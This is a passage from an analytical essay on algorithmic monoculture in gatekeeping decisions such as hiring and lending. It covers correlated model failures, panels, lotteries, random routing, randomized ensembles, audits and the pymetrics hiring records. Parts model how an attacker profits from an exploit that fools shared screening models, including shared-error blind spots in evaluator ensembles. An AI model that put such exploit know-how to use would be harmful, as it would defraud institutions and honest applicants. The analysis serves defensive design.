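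The best arrangement therefore depends on how harm accumulates. In hiring, an unqualified person accepted by several employers can take only one job, so the later acceptances add little harm, which favors a shared model. In lending or insurance, losses may compound, which favors separate models. But they would compound only if an exploit caused losses large enough to threaten the institutions themselves. The losses from a few hundred bad loans spread across large banks would add up without compounding.

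### How strong the shared model has to be

In all these comparisons, the shared model has the same error rate as the separate ones. The error rate at which it would match them depends on how harms combine. If only a sender's first acceptance does harm, and the sender can't revise and resubmit, the shared model could wrongly pass up to 65% of bad documents before it did worse than ten separate models with error rates of 10%. If harms add up, it does worse once its error rate exceeds 10%. In the example where losses compound, the yearly chance of an exploit would have to fall from 10% to 1.9% for the shared model to match the separate ones.

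A shared model could be more secure because ten institutions with separate models pay for much of the same security work ten times. A single vendor can pool that money to hire better staff and do more testing. It can also see attacks on all its clients. Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed a similar idea in *Application Communities*, where identical copies of a program monitor for attacks and alert one another.

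However, pooling also raises the attacker's potential return. By the investment inequality, a model with ten times as many decisions can justify up to ten times as much spending on the search for an exploit. If ten institutions combine their security budgets, the attacker's prize may therefore grow as much as the defender's budget. The shared model improves on separate models only if pooled money buys more protection per dollar. Schneier's point about expertise makes this plausible, but nobody in this debate has measured these costs for gatekeepers. The institutions might also spend less in total once they share a vendor.

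The vendor also cannot count on keeping its scoring rule secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* that people can learn about a rule by observing its decisions, and that secrecy gives insiders an advantage over everyone else.

Hedden and Raghavan also expect market forces to limit the damage from monoculture, because a firm that can do better with its own source of information has a reason to stop using the shared one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a model of hiring where firms choose freely between shared and private rankings, the people hired are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible set of choices. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Kleinberg of Kleinberg and Raghavan.)

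Kleinberg and colleagues' guarantee requires every ranking to be at least as likely to put the better of two candidates first as the worse one. They do not model attackers, but a successful exploit breaks this condition because the attacker deliberately puts a worse candidate ahead of a better one. They also prove a weaker guarantee for rankings that violate the condition to a limited degree. If a ranking can be twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the guarantee falls from a half to a fifth of the best possible total. If it can be ten times as likely, the guarantee falls to about 1%, and for an exploit that always works, the theorem gives no guarantee. These figures are worst cases, not forecasts.

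## The case for using deliberately different models

In the investment example, ten unrelated models were a poor target because each needed its own $50,000 exploit. Advocates of polyculture want institutions to create that situation on purpose by relying on models that fail on different documents. Models from different vendors may still fail on the same ones. Engineers who build safety-critical software ran into the same problem in the 1980s, when they had several teams write the same program separately, hoping the versions would fail independently.

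### Why separately built systems fail together

In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why that hope was unrealistic. Their model randomly draws a program from all those that developers might write to a given specification, and an input from those that arise in use. For each input *x*, *θ*(*x*) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call this probability the input's difficulty.

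Two programs drawn separately both fail on a given input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*)

E[*θ*]² would be the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is never negative, so the true probability is at least this high, and equals it only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 10% of bad documents are hard to catch and each fools a randomly chosen gatekeeper with probability 0.8, while the other 90% do so with probability 0.02. A gatekeeper then passes 9.8% of bad documents. Two gatekeepers both pass 6.4% of them (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02²), compared with 1.0% if their failures were independent. The failures overlap even though neither gatekeeper was copied from the other, because a document that fools the first is probably one of the hard ones, which raises its chance of fooling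 the second from 9.8% to 66%.

Eckhardt and Lee showed how much correlated failures can matter even when programs are very reliable. In one of their examples, programs fail on average on two in 10,000 inputs, and a majority vote has to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but with correlated failures the vote needs seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the figures for how difficulty varies across inputs, because almost no data existed.

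They also assume that inputs arrive by chance, which is too optimistic for a gatekeeper. A sender who can work out which documents are hard will submit only those. Two gatekeepers would both pass 64% of them, and if the sender tried ten institutions with separately built models, eight would accept on average. So a set of models can do well against ordinary bad documents and still offer little protection against someone who looks for inputs with a high *θ*.

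### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for an anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and checked the results against another program that had already passed several million.

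Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form. More than one student remembered that the angle might be zero but forgot that it might be 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so common teachers can't explain them.

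The experiment also showed a large benefit from diversity, although it is often cited as a case against it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Knight and Leveson examined every group of three programs deciding by majority vote and found that these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly written by people with little professional experience, so the exact ratios may not carry over to other software, let alone to AI models.

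### Making the methods differ

The students were free to work as they liked, and any differences between their programs arose by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if developers use different methods on purpose. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and for one program built with method A and another with method B,

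P(both fail) = E[*θ*_A] E[*θ*_B] + Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Two programs made by different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent programs would, if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose that in the gatekeeper example each method again produces models with a 9.8% error rate, but the overlap between their hard documents varies.

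| Hard documents | Bad documents that pass both models |
|---|---|
| The same 10% for both methods | 6.4% |
| Half of them the same | 3.4% |
| Entirely different | 0.35% |
| *Independent failures, for comparison* | *1.0%* |

It is doubtful that negative covariance can be achieved in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they compared the programs from the two universities. They found a negative correlation in data from another experiment, where researchers had planted the errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived.

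A second model that fails on different documents from the first may still be a worse choice than another model of the original kind if it fails far more often. Shared testing can also undo some of the diversity between models. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable while possibly making the programs more alike. If gatekeeper vendors all test against the same collection of known attacks, they may fix the same weaknesses and leave the same ones in place.

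Recent evidence is discouraging for institutions that buy their models and hope to vary the method by choosing another provider. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models judge which of two answers was better. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91–93% accurate, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between providers (0.42) as among three Google Gemini models (0.40).

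Errors were much less correlated (0.07) between a leading model and a small open-weight one, which anyone can download, but the small models were also much less accurate. A panel of six leading models and five small ones reached 91.5% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 90.0% for the six leading models alone and 93.3% for the best three. A buyer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to get models that fail differently.

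### How much variety one dataset can supply

Institutions that train their own models may have only one set of records to learn from. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a learner with a single dataset can produce *k* models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. They have in mind an honest applicant who applies to *k* lenders or employers and is rejected by all of them.

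Their benchmark is training on separate data. If a model trained on a random sample misjudges a particular applicant with probability *q*, then models trained on *t* independent samples all misjudge her with probability *q*ᵗ. When *q* is 10%, two samples bring this down to 1% and three to 0.1%. Someone with one large dataset can get the same effect by cutting it into *t* parts, as long as each part is big enough to train an accurate model. The number of such models that a dataset can yield is therefore roughly its size divided by the amount of data one model needs. (The errors are independent only for a given applicant. Some applicants are harder to judge than others, so across all applicants Eckhardt and Lee's variance term returns.)

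A cheaper approach is to train repeatedly on all the data, with fresh random choices each time. This helps if those random choices caused the error, but not if the data were misleading about the applicant. Cohen and colleagues make this precise for training methods that are stable, in the sense that two different samples lead to the same prediction about her with probability at least 1 − *ρ* when the random choices are the same. If *q* is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible datasets,

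P(all *k* models misjudge her) ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

With *q* at 10% and *ρ* at 1%, the bound is 2.7% for three models and 0.24% for five, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. However, stable training takes a lot of data. The known general method needs an amount that grows with 1/*ρ*³, so Cohen and colleagues recommend splitting the dataset unless stability is useful for some other reason.

They also prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance that every model misjudges a particular person to *γ* requires a dataset larger by at least a factor proportional to log(1/*γ*). For example, a dataset might be just large enough to include, on average, one member of a rare group of qualified applicants. About 37% of the time it will include none, and then every model trained on it may reject the whole group, so training more models on the same records doesn't help. A dataset *t* times as large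 misses the group with probability about e⁻ᵗ. Getting this below 1% takes nearly five times as much data, and below 0.1% about seven times as much.

A shared foundation model adds another source of joint error, which can be calculated in the same way as Eckhardt and Lee's. Suppose that products built on one in ten foundation models have an 80% chance of misjudging a certain applicant, and products built on the other nine have a 2% chance. Two products would both misjudge her 6.4% of the time if they shared a foundation model, compared with 1.0% if their foundation models were chosen separately.

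Cohen and colleagues study inputs that nobody has chosen in order to fool the classifiers. Their bound for repeated training also covers only cases that a single model usually gets right. If training yields an error rate of at most 5% with 99% probability, at least 88% of cases meet this condition. An attacker would look for documents among the remaining cases, or write one unlike anything in the data.

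### Separate institutions and panels

Institutions can each use a different model, or one institution can use a panel of different models. Requiring every model on a panel to accept a document affects applicants very differently from requiring only one to accept it.

The table compares these arrangements for three models. Each model wrongly passes 9.8% of bad documents, and the errors either are independent or follow the earlier example, in which 10% of documents are hard for every model. For simplicity, the models wrongly reject good documents at the same rates and in the same pattern.

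| Arrangement | Bad document gets in (independent / shared difficulty) | Good document gets in nowhere (independent / shared difficulty) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 9.8% / 9.8% | 9.8% / 9.8% |
| Panel, all must accept | 0.1% / 5.1% | 26.6% / 15.2% |
| Panel, majority decides | 2.7% / 9.1% | 2.7% / 9.1% |
| Panel, any may accept | 26.6% / 15.2% | 0.1% / 5.1% |
| Three institutions, one model each | 26.6% / 15.2% | 0.1% / 5.1% |

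An honest applicant whom one model wrongly rejects does best when institutions use different models, because the next model may judge her correctly. Someone with a bad document gets the same second chance. If an institution uses a panel of models and requires all of them to accept, neither applicant gets that chance. The institution then keeps out nearly every bad document but turns away more than a quarter of the good ones. Both effects are smaller when the same documents are hard for all the models. This shared difficulty also nearly eliminates the benefit of a majority vote, because most models accept the hard bad documents. A majority of five models errs on 9.4% of bad documents, and a majority of very many models errs on 10%, slightly more than a single model.

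Real models can show the same pattern. On the legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer did not always win the vote. An institution could catch some of these errors by sending split votes to a person. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by every model produces no disagreement, so this review would miss it.

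Requiring all models to accept may protect against exploits much better than these figures suggest. In the investment example, an exploit that succeeded 30% of the time earned $50 per use on average. If two models must both accept and each needs its own exploit, a document containing both exploits succeeds 9% of the time and earns $8 on average (9% of $200, less the $10 cost). With three models, it succeeds 2.7% of the time and loses $4.60 on average. This assumes that the exploits succeed independently and don't interfere with one another. If a single exploit works on all three models, the panel adds no protection, so its value depends on how often exploits transfer between the models institutions use.

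An institution can also use its models in sequence. In Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, a person moves up or down through a series of increasingly demanding tests and can either improve or game each test, which takes less effort. Improvement carries over to later tests, though it fades with time, whereas people have to start gaming again at each test. If the tests get harder in small enough steps, improving can be the better choice in the long run even though it takes more effort. Under other sequences, gaming is the better choice, and completely unqualified people reach high levels. The advantage for honest people depends on others having to game each test anew, which they don't if every stage evaluates the same résumé.

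### Whether models can differ on request

Institutions that share a model might try to get some variety without buying another by instructing it to decide differently from its copies elsewhere. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how well language models follow this kind of instruction. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 open-ended prompts, such as naming a city or a color. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others would earn a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer, or for giving a different one. Models were always paired with other models, and people with other people.

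| Share of pairs giving the same answer | People | Copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% | 9% |

The models responded to the reward, but they were much better than people at matching and worse at differing. In the last condition, they wrote mostly about choosing obscure answers, yet copies of the same model chose the same answer more than a quarter of the time. When they were supposed to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time. Ballestero and colleagues collected the answers in November 2025, and models that reason before answering already did better than the rest, so current models may have narrowed the gap.

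Naming a city also differs from judging an applicant, because thousands of cities would be acceptable answers. If copies of a gatekeeper disagree about a clearly qualified applicant, at least one of them is wrong. The experiment is more relevant to borderline cases, where more than one decision is defensible.

Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make copies of a model differ more. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had no statistically significant effect. Giving each copy the age, occupation and other traits of a human participant brought its behavior closer to people's, but the models still lagged well behind people when they had to differ. Having each copy list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random worked better. With this method, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, and different models agreed 4% of the time.

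## The case for adding randomness to decisions

Random draws helped copies of one model give different answers, and institutions can also add randomness to their own decisions. They can hold a lottery among applicants with similar scores, pick at random which of several models reads each case, or send a random sample of cases to a person for review. Some supporters of randomness want to treat honest applicants more fairly, while others want to reduce the gains from manipulation, and these aims can call for different designs.

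### Lotteries among close cases

The fairness argument starts from outcome homogenization, an objection to shared algorithms that Hedden and Raghavan credit to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and co-authors. In 2022, Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that an arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when it shuts someone out of many opportunities at once. They recommended keeping several models that perform about equally well but make different mistakes, and choosing one at random for each decision. An applicant whom one model always rejects would then sometimes pass.

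Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) also argue for randomizing the outcome itself in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness gives people claims to goods, some stronger than others. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and one would have a 51% chance of surviving with it and the other a 49% chance. Always choosing the first leaves the second with no chance of getting it, although their claims are almost equal. Broome would hold a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim.

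A weighted lottery could give a kidney to a patient with a 1% chance of survival over one with a 99% chance. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a partial lottery. If there are places for a quarter of the applicants, the top eighth get in outright, and the next quarter of the applicants draw lots for the remaining places.

In a simulation where most claims were near the average, this lottery reduced the expected benefit by about 2%. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people whom all of them rejected fell by over 20%. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss unemployment records to simulate giving help to the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Without a lottery, 63.3% of those selected stayed unemployed for at least a year, and the partial lottery lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

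A lottery can reduce performance even less if it concentrates on people for whom models' predictions differ. Jain and colleagues trained 11 versions of a model on different samples of the data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter got help outright. Those placed there by only some versions entered a lottery, weighted by how many versions had placed them there. With one type of model, this method allocated 32% of the places by lottery and reduced performance by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for an equally large lottery around the cutoff.

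Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates differ in merit, so their claims are unequal. They note that Broome gives no argument for extending lotteries to unequal claims, and suggest that fairness may just require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. Even if the ideal chances were 90% and 10%, always choosing the stronger candidate would come closer to them than a coin toss. They also doubt that passing a screening stage is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

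Their reply is most convincing when an institution knows how strong each claim is. A model only estimates this, and if equally accurate models disagree about which of two applicants is better, the one a single model scores higher may not have the stronger claim. The Swiss results suggest that a lottery among such applicants would do the institution little harm.

### How a lottery can discourage manipulation

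With a strict cutoff, one extra point can take an applicant from certain rejection to certain acceptance. If the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score, the same point is worth much less.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) analyzes this effect in a model where an institution judges applicants on one feature, such as a test score. The institution publicly commits to a probability of acceptance for each score. Applicants raise their scores if the better chance of acceptance is worth more to them than the effort or expense, but doing so doesn't make them better qualified.

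In one example, half the applicants are unqualified and score 1, and the other half are qualified and score 2. Raising a score from 1 to 2 costs half as much as acceptance is worth. If the institution accepts only people who score 2, all the unqualified applicants raise their scores and get in, so it is right about only 50% of applicants. If it also accepts a random half of the people who score 1, raising a score adds only a 50% chance of acceptance, which is worth no more than it costs, so nobody does it. The institution then accepts every qualified applicant and half of the unqualified ones, and is right 75% of the time.

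A rule under which the chance of acceptance rises gradually with the score discourages cheating by giving unqualified people a decent chance without it. Braverman and Garg prove that a rule under which nobody gains by manipulating is always among the most efficient, if efficiency means accuracy minus the effort qualified people spend on raising their scores. The less effort manipulation takes, the more slowly the chance of acceptance has to rise with the score. If an exploit takes almost no effort, such a rule has to treat qualified and unqualified applicants almost alike.

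The partial lottery discourages small embellishments near the old cutoff, but a document can avoid the draw if an exploit lifts it into the top eighth.

Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, extend the analysis to any number of features. In their model, the institution draws a new classifier for each case, and applicants know the odds but not the result of the draw. The best random rule is never worse than the best fixed rule, because the institution can give one classifier a probability of 100%. They prove that the best random rule is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good classifiers that don't share a best response. Applicants then have to guess which classifier to game, or give up on gaming.

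The institution also has to keep its promise to randomize. In Braverman and Garg's example, once nobody manipulates their score, the institution can tell from the scores exactly who is qualified. It could then raise its accuracy from 75% to 100% by quietly rejecting everyone who scores 1. If applicants expect this, they will start manipulating again. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best fixed one creates the same temptation.

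The temptation is greater when there are many institutions, because each has little influence on whether applicants manipulate. The institutions would also have to coordinate their odds. If three institutions each accept unqualified applicants half the time, an unqualified applicant who tries all three has an 87.5% chance of getting in somewhere. To keep that chance at 50%, each institution could accept them only about 21% of the time. A shared vendor could solve both problems by running the draw for all its clients.

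Braverman and Garg suggest limiting the information institutions receive, because an institution that sees only a noisy score can't go back to using the exact one. In their example, a fixed cutoff applied to noisy scores is more accurate than any fixed rule applied to exact scores.

### Sending each case to a random model

Suppose a vendor has four models, and an exploit always beats one of them and never the other three. If the vendor sends each case to a random model, the exploit succeeds 25% of the time. However, a sender who gets a new random model with each submission has a 68% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (1 − 0.75⁴), and a 94% chance in ten.

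The vendor could instead assign each institution one of the four models permanently. The table compares the two arrangements for 100 institutions, 25 of which would have the vulnerable model under permanent assignment. In every row except the second, a sender submits 40 documents containing the exploit to each institution.

| | Permanent assignment | Random routing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that get through | 1,000 | 1,000 on average |
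| Documents that get through if the sender aims all 4,000 at the 25 institutions | 4,000 | 1,000 on average |
| Successes at each institution | 40 at 25 institutions, none at the others | 10 on average |
| Institutions with 20 or more successes | 25 | 0.06 on average |
| Institutions with 8 or more successes | 25 | 82 on average |

Random routing removes the benefit of knowing which model an institution uses, and it spreads losses more evenly. Whether spreading the losses helps depends on how much each institution can withstand. If 20 bad loans would ruin a lender, permanent assignment ruins 25 lenders and random routing probably ruins none. If 8 bad loans would ruin a lender, random routing ruins about 82.

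Random routing also makes exploits less profitable. If the exploit in the investment example works on only one of four models, random routing reduces its success rate from 30% to 7.5% and its average return from $50 to $5. The attacker would need 10,000 decisions instead of 1,000 to recover the $50,000 discovery cost. Permanently assigning each institution to one model would produce the same average at first, but the attacker could learn from each acceptance which institutions to target.

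With enough models, the exploit loses money however many decisions it reaches. If it works on *s* of *m* models, each use loses money on average when

*s*/*m* < *c*/(*qv*)

where *q* is its success rate on the models it works on. In the example, the right-hand side is one sixth, so an exploit that works on a single model stops paying once there are seven or more. If submissions cost almost nothing, random routing hardly deters anyone, and if the exploit works on every model, it gives no protection at all.

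The vendor can prevent repeated tries by drawing one model per applicant and using it for that person at every institution. A sender whose document goes to one of the three sound models would then fail everywhere. But an honest applicant who draws a model that misjudges her would also fail everywhere, which is the exclusion that Creel and Hellman wanted randomness to prevent. Protecting her requires a new draw at each institution, which would give the sender repeated tries again.

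Random routing lowers accuracy if some models are better than others. If four models have error rates of 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, choosing among them at random gives an average error rate of 11%, compared with 8% for always using the best.

### Whether randomized ensembles stay robust

Researchers have tested random choice among models as a defense for image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes too small for people to notice. Some early results didn't hold up under stronger tests. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) re-examined a method from 2020 that trains two models and picks one at random for each image. In one comparison, the pair appeared to classify 61.1% of manipulated images correctly, compared with 45.7% for a single model. Under a stronger attack, the pair's accuracy was 40.7%, lower than the single model's. Dbouk and Shanbhag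 found the same reversal with five model designs and on four image datasets.

They also tested three models trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on manipulations designed for the others, but the stronger attack still reduced the accuracy of choosing among them at random from 43.4% to 14.9%. On average, fewer than one of the three models classified a manipulated image correctly, so many of the manipulations must have fooled at least two models at once. An attacker may therefore be able to design one exploit that beats every model, even when exploits designed for one model rarely work on the others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already warned that even a huge number of random choices may not make a defense much harder to beat.

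In later work, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, calculated exactly when random choice between two models helps. Let *η*₁ and *η*₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model. Let *d* be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change. Random choice is better than using the more robust model alone only if *d* is larger than the difference between *η*₁ and *η*₂. The best odds are then 50–50, and the attacker succeeds with probability

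½(*η*₁ + *η*₂ − *d*)

Suppose an attacker can fool either model on the same 40% of inputs, and on half of those (20% of all inputs) no single change fools both. Choosing between the models at random then reduces the attacker's success rate from 40% to 30%. Even if no change ever fooled both models, the rate would fall only to 20%. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that transfer makes a large *d* very difficult to achieve in practice.

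They used these results to train better ensembles, which kept a modest advantage under the stronger attack. In one test, choosing randomly among five models gave 47.4% accuracy on manipulated images, compared with 42.0% for a single model. Ensembles that ran every model and combined the outputs did about as well, so the main benefit of randomness was reduced computing. All these tests limited how much the attacker could change an image, whereas an applicant can rewrite an entire document.

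### Keeping applicants uncertain about the rule

An institution can also leave applicants unsure which qualities it will reward. Jeremy Bentham recommended this in 1830 for civil service examinations, because candidates who can't predict the questions have to study the whole subject.

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) examines the idea in a model of a worker with two tasks. One type of worker finds the first task easier and the other type finds the second easier. The worker knows his type, but the employer doesn't. The employer wants effort on both tasks, and pay rises in proportion to measured performance on each. If the worker knows the rates of pay in advance, no choice of such contracts can get both types to put effort into both tasks. The employer can instead commit to tossing a coin after the work is done to choose between a contract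 that pays more for one task and one that pays more for the other. Because the worker dislikes risk, he then has a reason to do some of both.

The employer has to compensate the worker for the added risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that the coin toss can still be better for the employer, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when he strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance precisely. The coin toss is worse if the worker has no private information, if he doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Its advantage also depends on keeping contracts simple, since a complicated enough transparent contract could provide the same incentives at lower cost.

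This kind of uncertainty is more likely to influence an ordinary applicant than a professional attacker. Someone applying for a job she badly wants may try to improve in several ways rather than rely on one. A business that uses an exploit on thousands of cases cares mainly about the average return, so uncertainty deters it only by lowering that average.

Publishing the odds of a random rule is different from keeping a fixed rule secret. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find that secrecy can backfire. In their model, people apply one at a time, and the institution revises its rule as it learns from mistakes. If it hides the current rule, applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each earlier rule counts *γ* times as much as the one after it.

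In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the institution's mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9. Even after the institution finds a good rule, it may wrongly reject qualified applicants because they keep presenting themselves in ways that suited earlier rules. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different profiles that applicants can make look the same. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would make no mistakes if everyone knew it. They consider only institutions that revise their rules without using chance, so their result is an argument against secrecy but not against a published lottery.

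### Random audits and the duty to explain

Lotteries and random routing can give identical applicants different outcomes, which Braverman and Garg note may be illegal in some settings. Randomness also makes decisions harder to explain. Telling an applicant that she lost a draw doesn't help her improve her next application. With random routing, the institution can explain the assigned model's decision, but she can object that another model would have accepted her.

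Jain and colleagues themselves consider lotteries unfair in criminal justice, where a court should judge each defendant without comparing them with others. The same reasoning applies to an insurer that owes payment on every valid claim, since valid claims don't compete with each other.

Random audits largely avoid these problems because every case faces the same standard and chance determines only which ones a person checks. Suppose an institution audits a random share *a* of the cases its model accepts, and the auditors always recognize the exploit. If a sender who is caught loses the acceptance and pays a penalty *L*, the average return per use is

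*q*[(1 − *a*)*v* − *aL*] − *c*

In the investment example, with no penalty, the institution would have to audit 83% of accepted cases to make the exploit unprofitable. A $1,000 penalty would reduce that to 14%, and a $5,000 penalty to about 3%. If the attacker sells the exploit to applicants, the penalty falls on the buyers and lowers what they will pay for it. Large penalties also do more harm when an auditor mistakenly accuses an honest applicant.

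Even a small audit program can discover an exploit early. The attacker in the example breaks even after 1,000 uses, about 300 of which succeed. If the institution audits 1% of accepted cases, it has a 95% chance of checking at least one of those 300 by then. But the auditors need to check the extracted text as well as the page.

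## How far decisions coincide when institutions share a supplier

The case for varying or randomizing gatekeepers depends on how similar their decisions already are. Market shares give only a rough idea of this. In 2026, Jobscan, a résumé-help company, detected applicant tracking systems, which collect and sort applications, at 97.4% of Fortune 500 companies. In 2025, 39.2% of Fortune 500 companies used Workday's system. Workday (2026) counts more than 65% of the Fortune 500 as customers, but that includes companies that buy only its other products, such as accounting software. By May 2023, HireVue's algorithms had reached eight of the ten largest US federal agencies.

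An employer can store applications in a vendor's system without letting a model rank them, and two employers with the same vendor may use different models. Researchers need records of employers' decisions to find out whether the decisions coincide, but vendors rarely release those records.

### The pymetrics records

The best evidence comes from pymetrics, which gave Bommasani and colleagues its records and had no power to veto their findings. The records cover 4,197,168 applications, all screened by pymetrics, that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

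Employers rarely used the same model. Although 42 models served more than one company, only 142 pairs of employers shared a model, about 1.2% of all possible pairs, and very few people applied to both employers in such a pair. The study therefore mostly measures how often different models from one vendor give the same result for the same person.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% failed the screening for all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten. If the models had decided independently and each had rejected 41.8% of applications, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that accounts for the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and total rejection was still more common than it would be if the decisions were independent. The 4% figure comes from only 522 people,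 about 21 of whom failed everywhere.

People who keep failing have more reason to keep applying, so those with ten applications may be weaker candidates than average. A simulation that pymetrics ran at the researchers' request avoids this problem by putting 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. It produced results for 939 applicants, all of whom passed at least 52 models.

Since nobody applies everywhere, Bommasani and colleagues then limited the choice to models that had screened some of the same people as the applicant's own models. This left an average of 145 models per applicant, compared with the 1.23 that had actually screened them. When the researchers drew models at random from these sets, it took 25 applications to bring the share of people rejected every time below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if the models had decided independently.

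The study also found racial disparities that vendor-wide averages hid. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, which satisfies the US guideline that each group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But 10.6% of the positions with enough data fell significantly short of that standard for Black applicants, and these positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. An audit that pools all of a vendor's clients could similarly miss an exploit that works at only some of them.

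### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier study by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters to see whether total rejection is just as common without a single vendor. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which applications received a callback. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and other personal details as one applicant, even if the home addresses differed.

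| Applications per fictitious applicant | Applicants | No callbacks, expected if independent | No callbacks, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The differences between the last two columns are no larger than chance would produce. Some of these companies probably used screening algorithms too, but not all from the same supplier. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in their own data may be specific to screening by a single supplier.

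The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in merit, which is the most obvious reason for unconnected employers to reject the same person. Suppose employers decide independently, but reject a tenth of applicants 83% of the time and everyone else 46% of the time. It would take 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if every applicant faced the same average rejection rate. The pymetrics simulation also produced the figures 25 and ten, but the employers in this example share nothing with one another.

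The study had no independent measure of applicants' merit, so it can't separate this explanation from the effect of a common supplier. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, an interview by Smith (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, said it contains no causal evidence. It is still plausible that the supplier contributed, because the models all evaluated the same game results.

### How far a dishonest score could have traveled

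Because pymetrics reused those results for 330 days, a score obtained by cheating could also have affected an applicant's later applications to other employers. This is an inference from how the system worked, since Bommasani and colleagues did not measure cheating. They considered the games harder to manipulate than the personality tests that some employers in the earlier study used.

A dishonest result that passed once would have been certain to pass again only at an employer with the same model, and employers rarely shared a model. Also, 84% of applicants applied to only one position, so they had no chance to reuse a result. A cheating method that many applicants could copy would have been a larger risk, because most of the games were the same for every position.

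### Errors shared across suppliers

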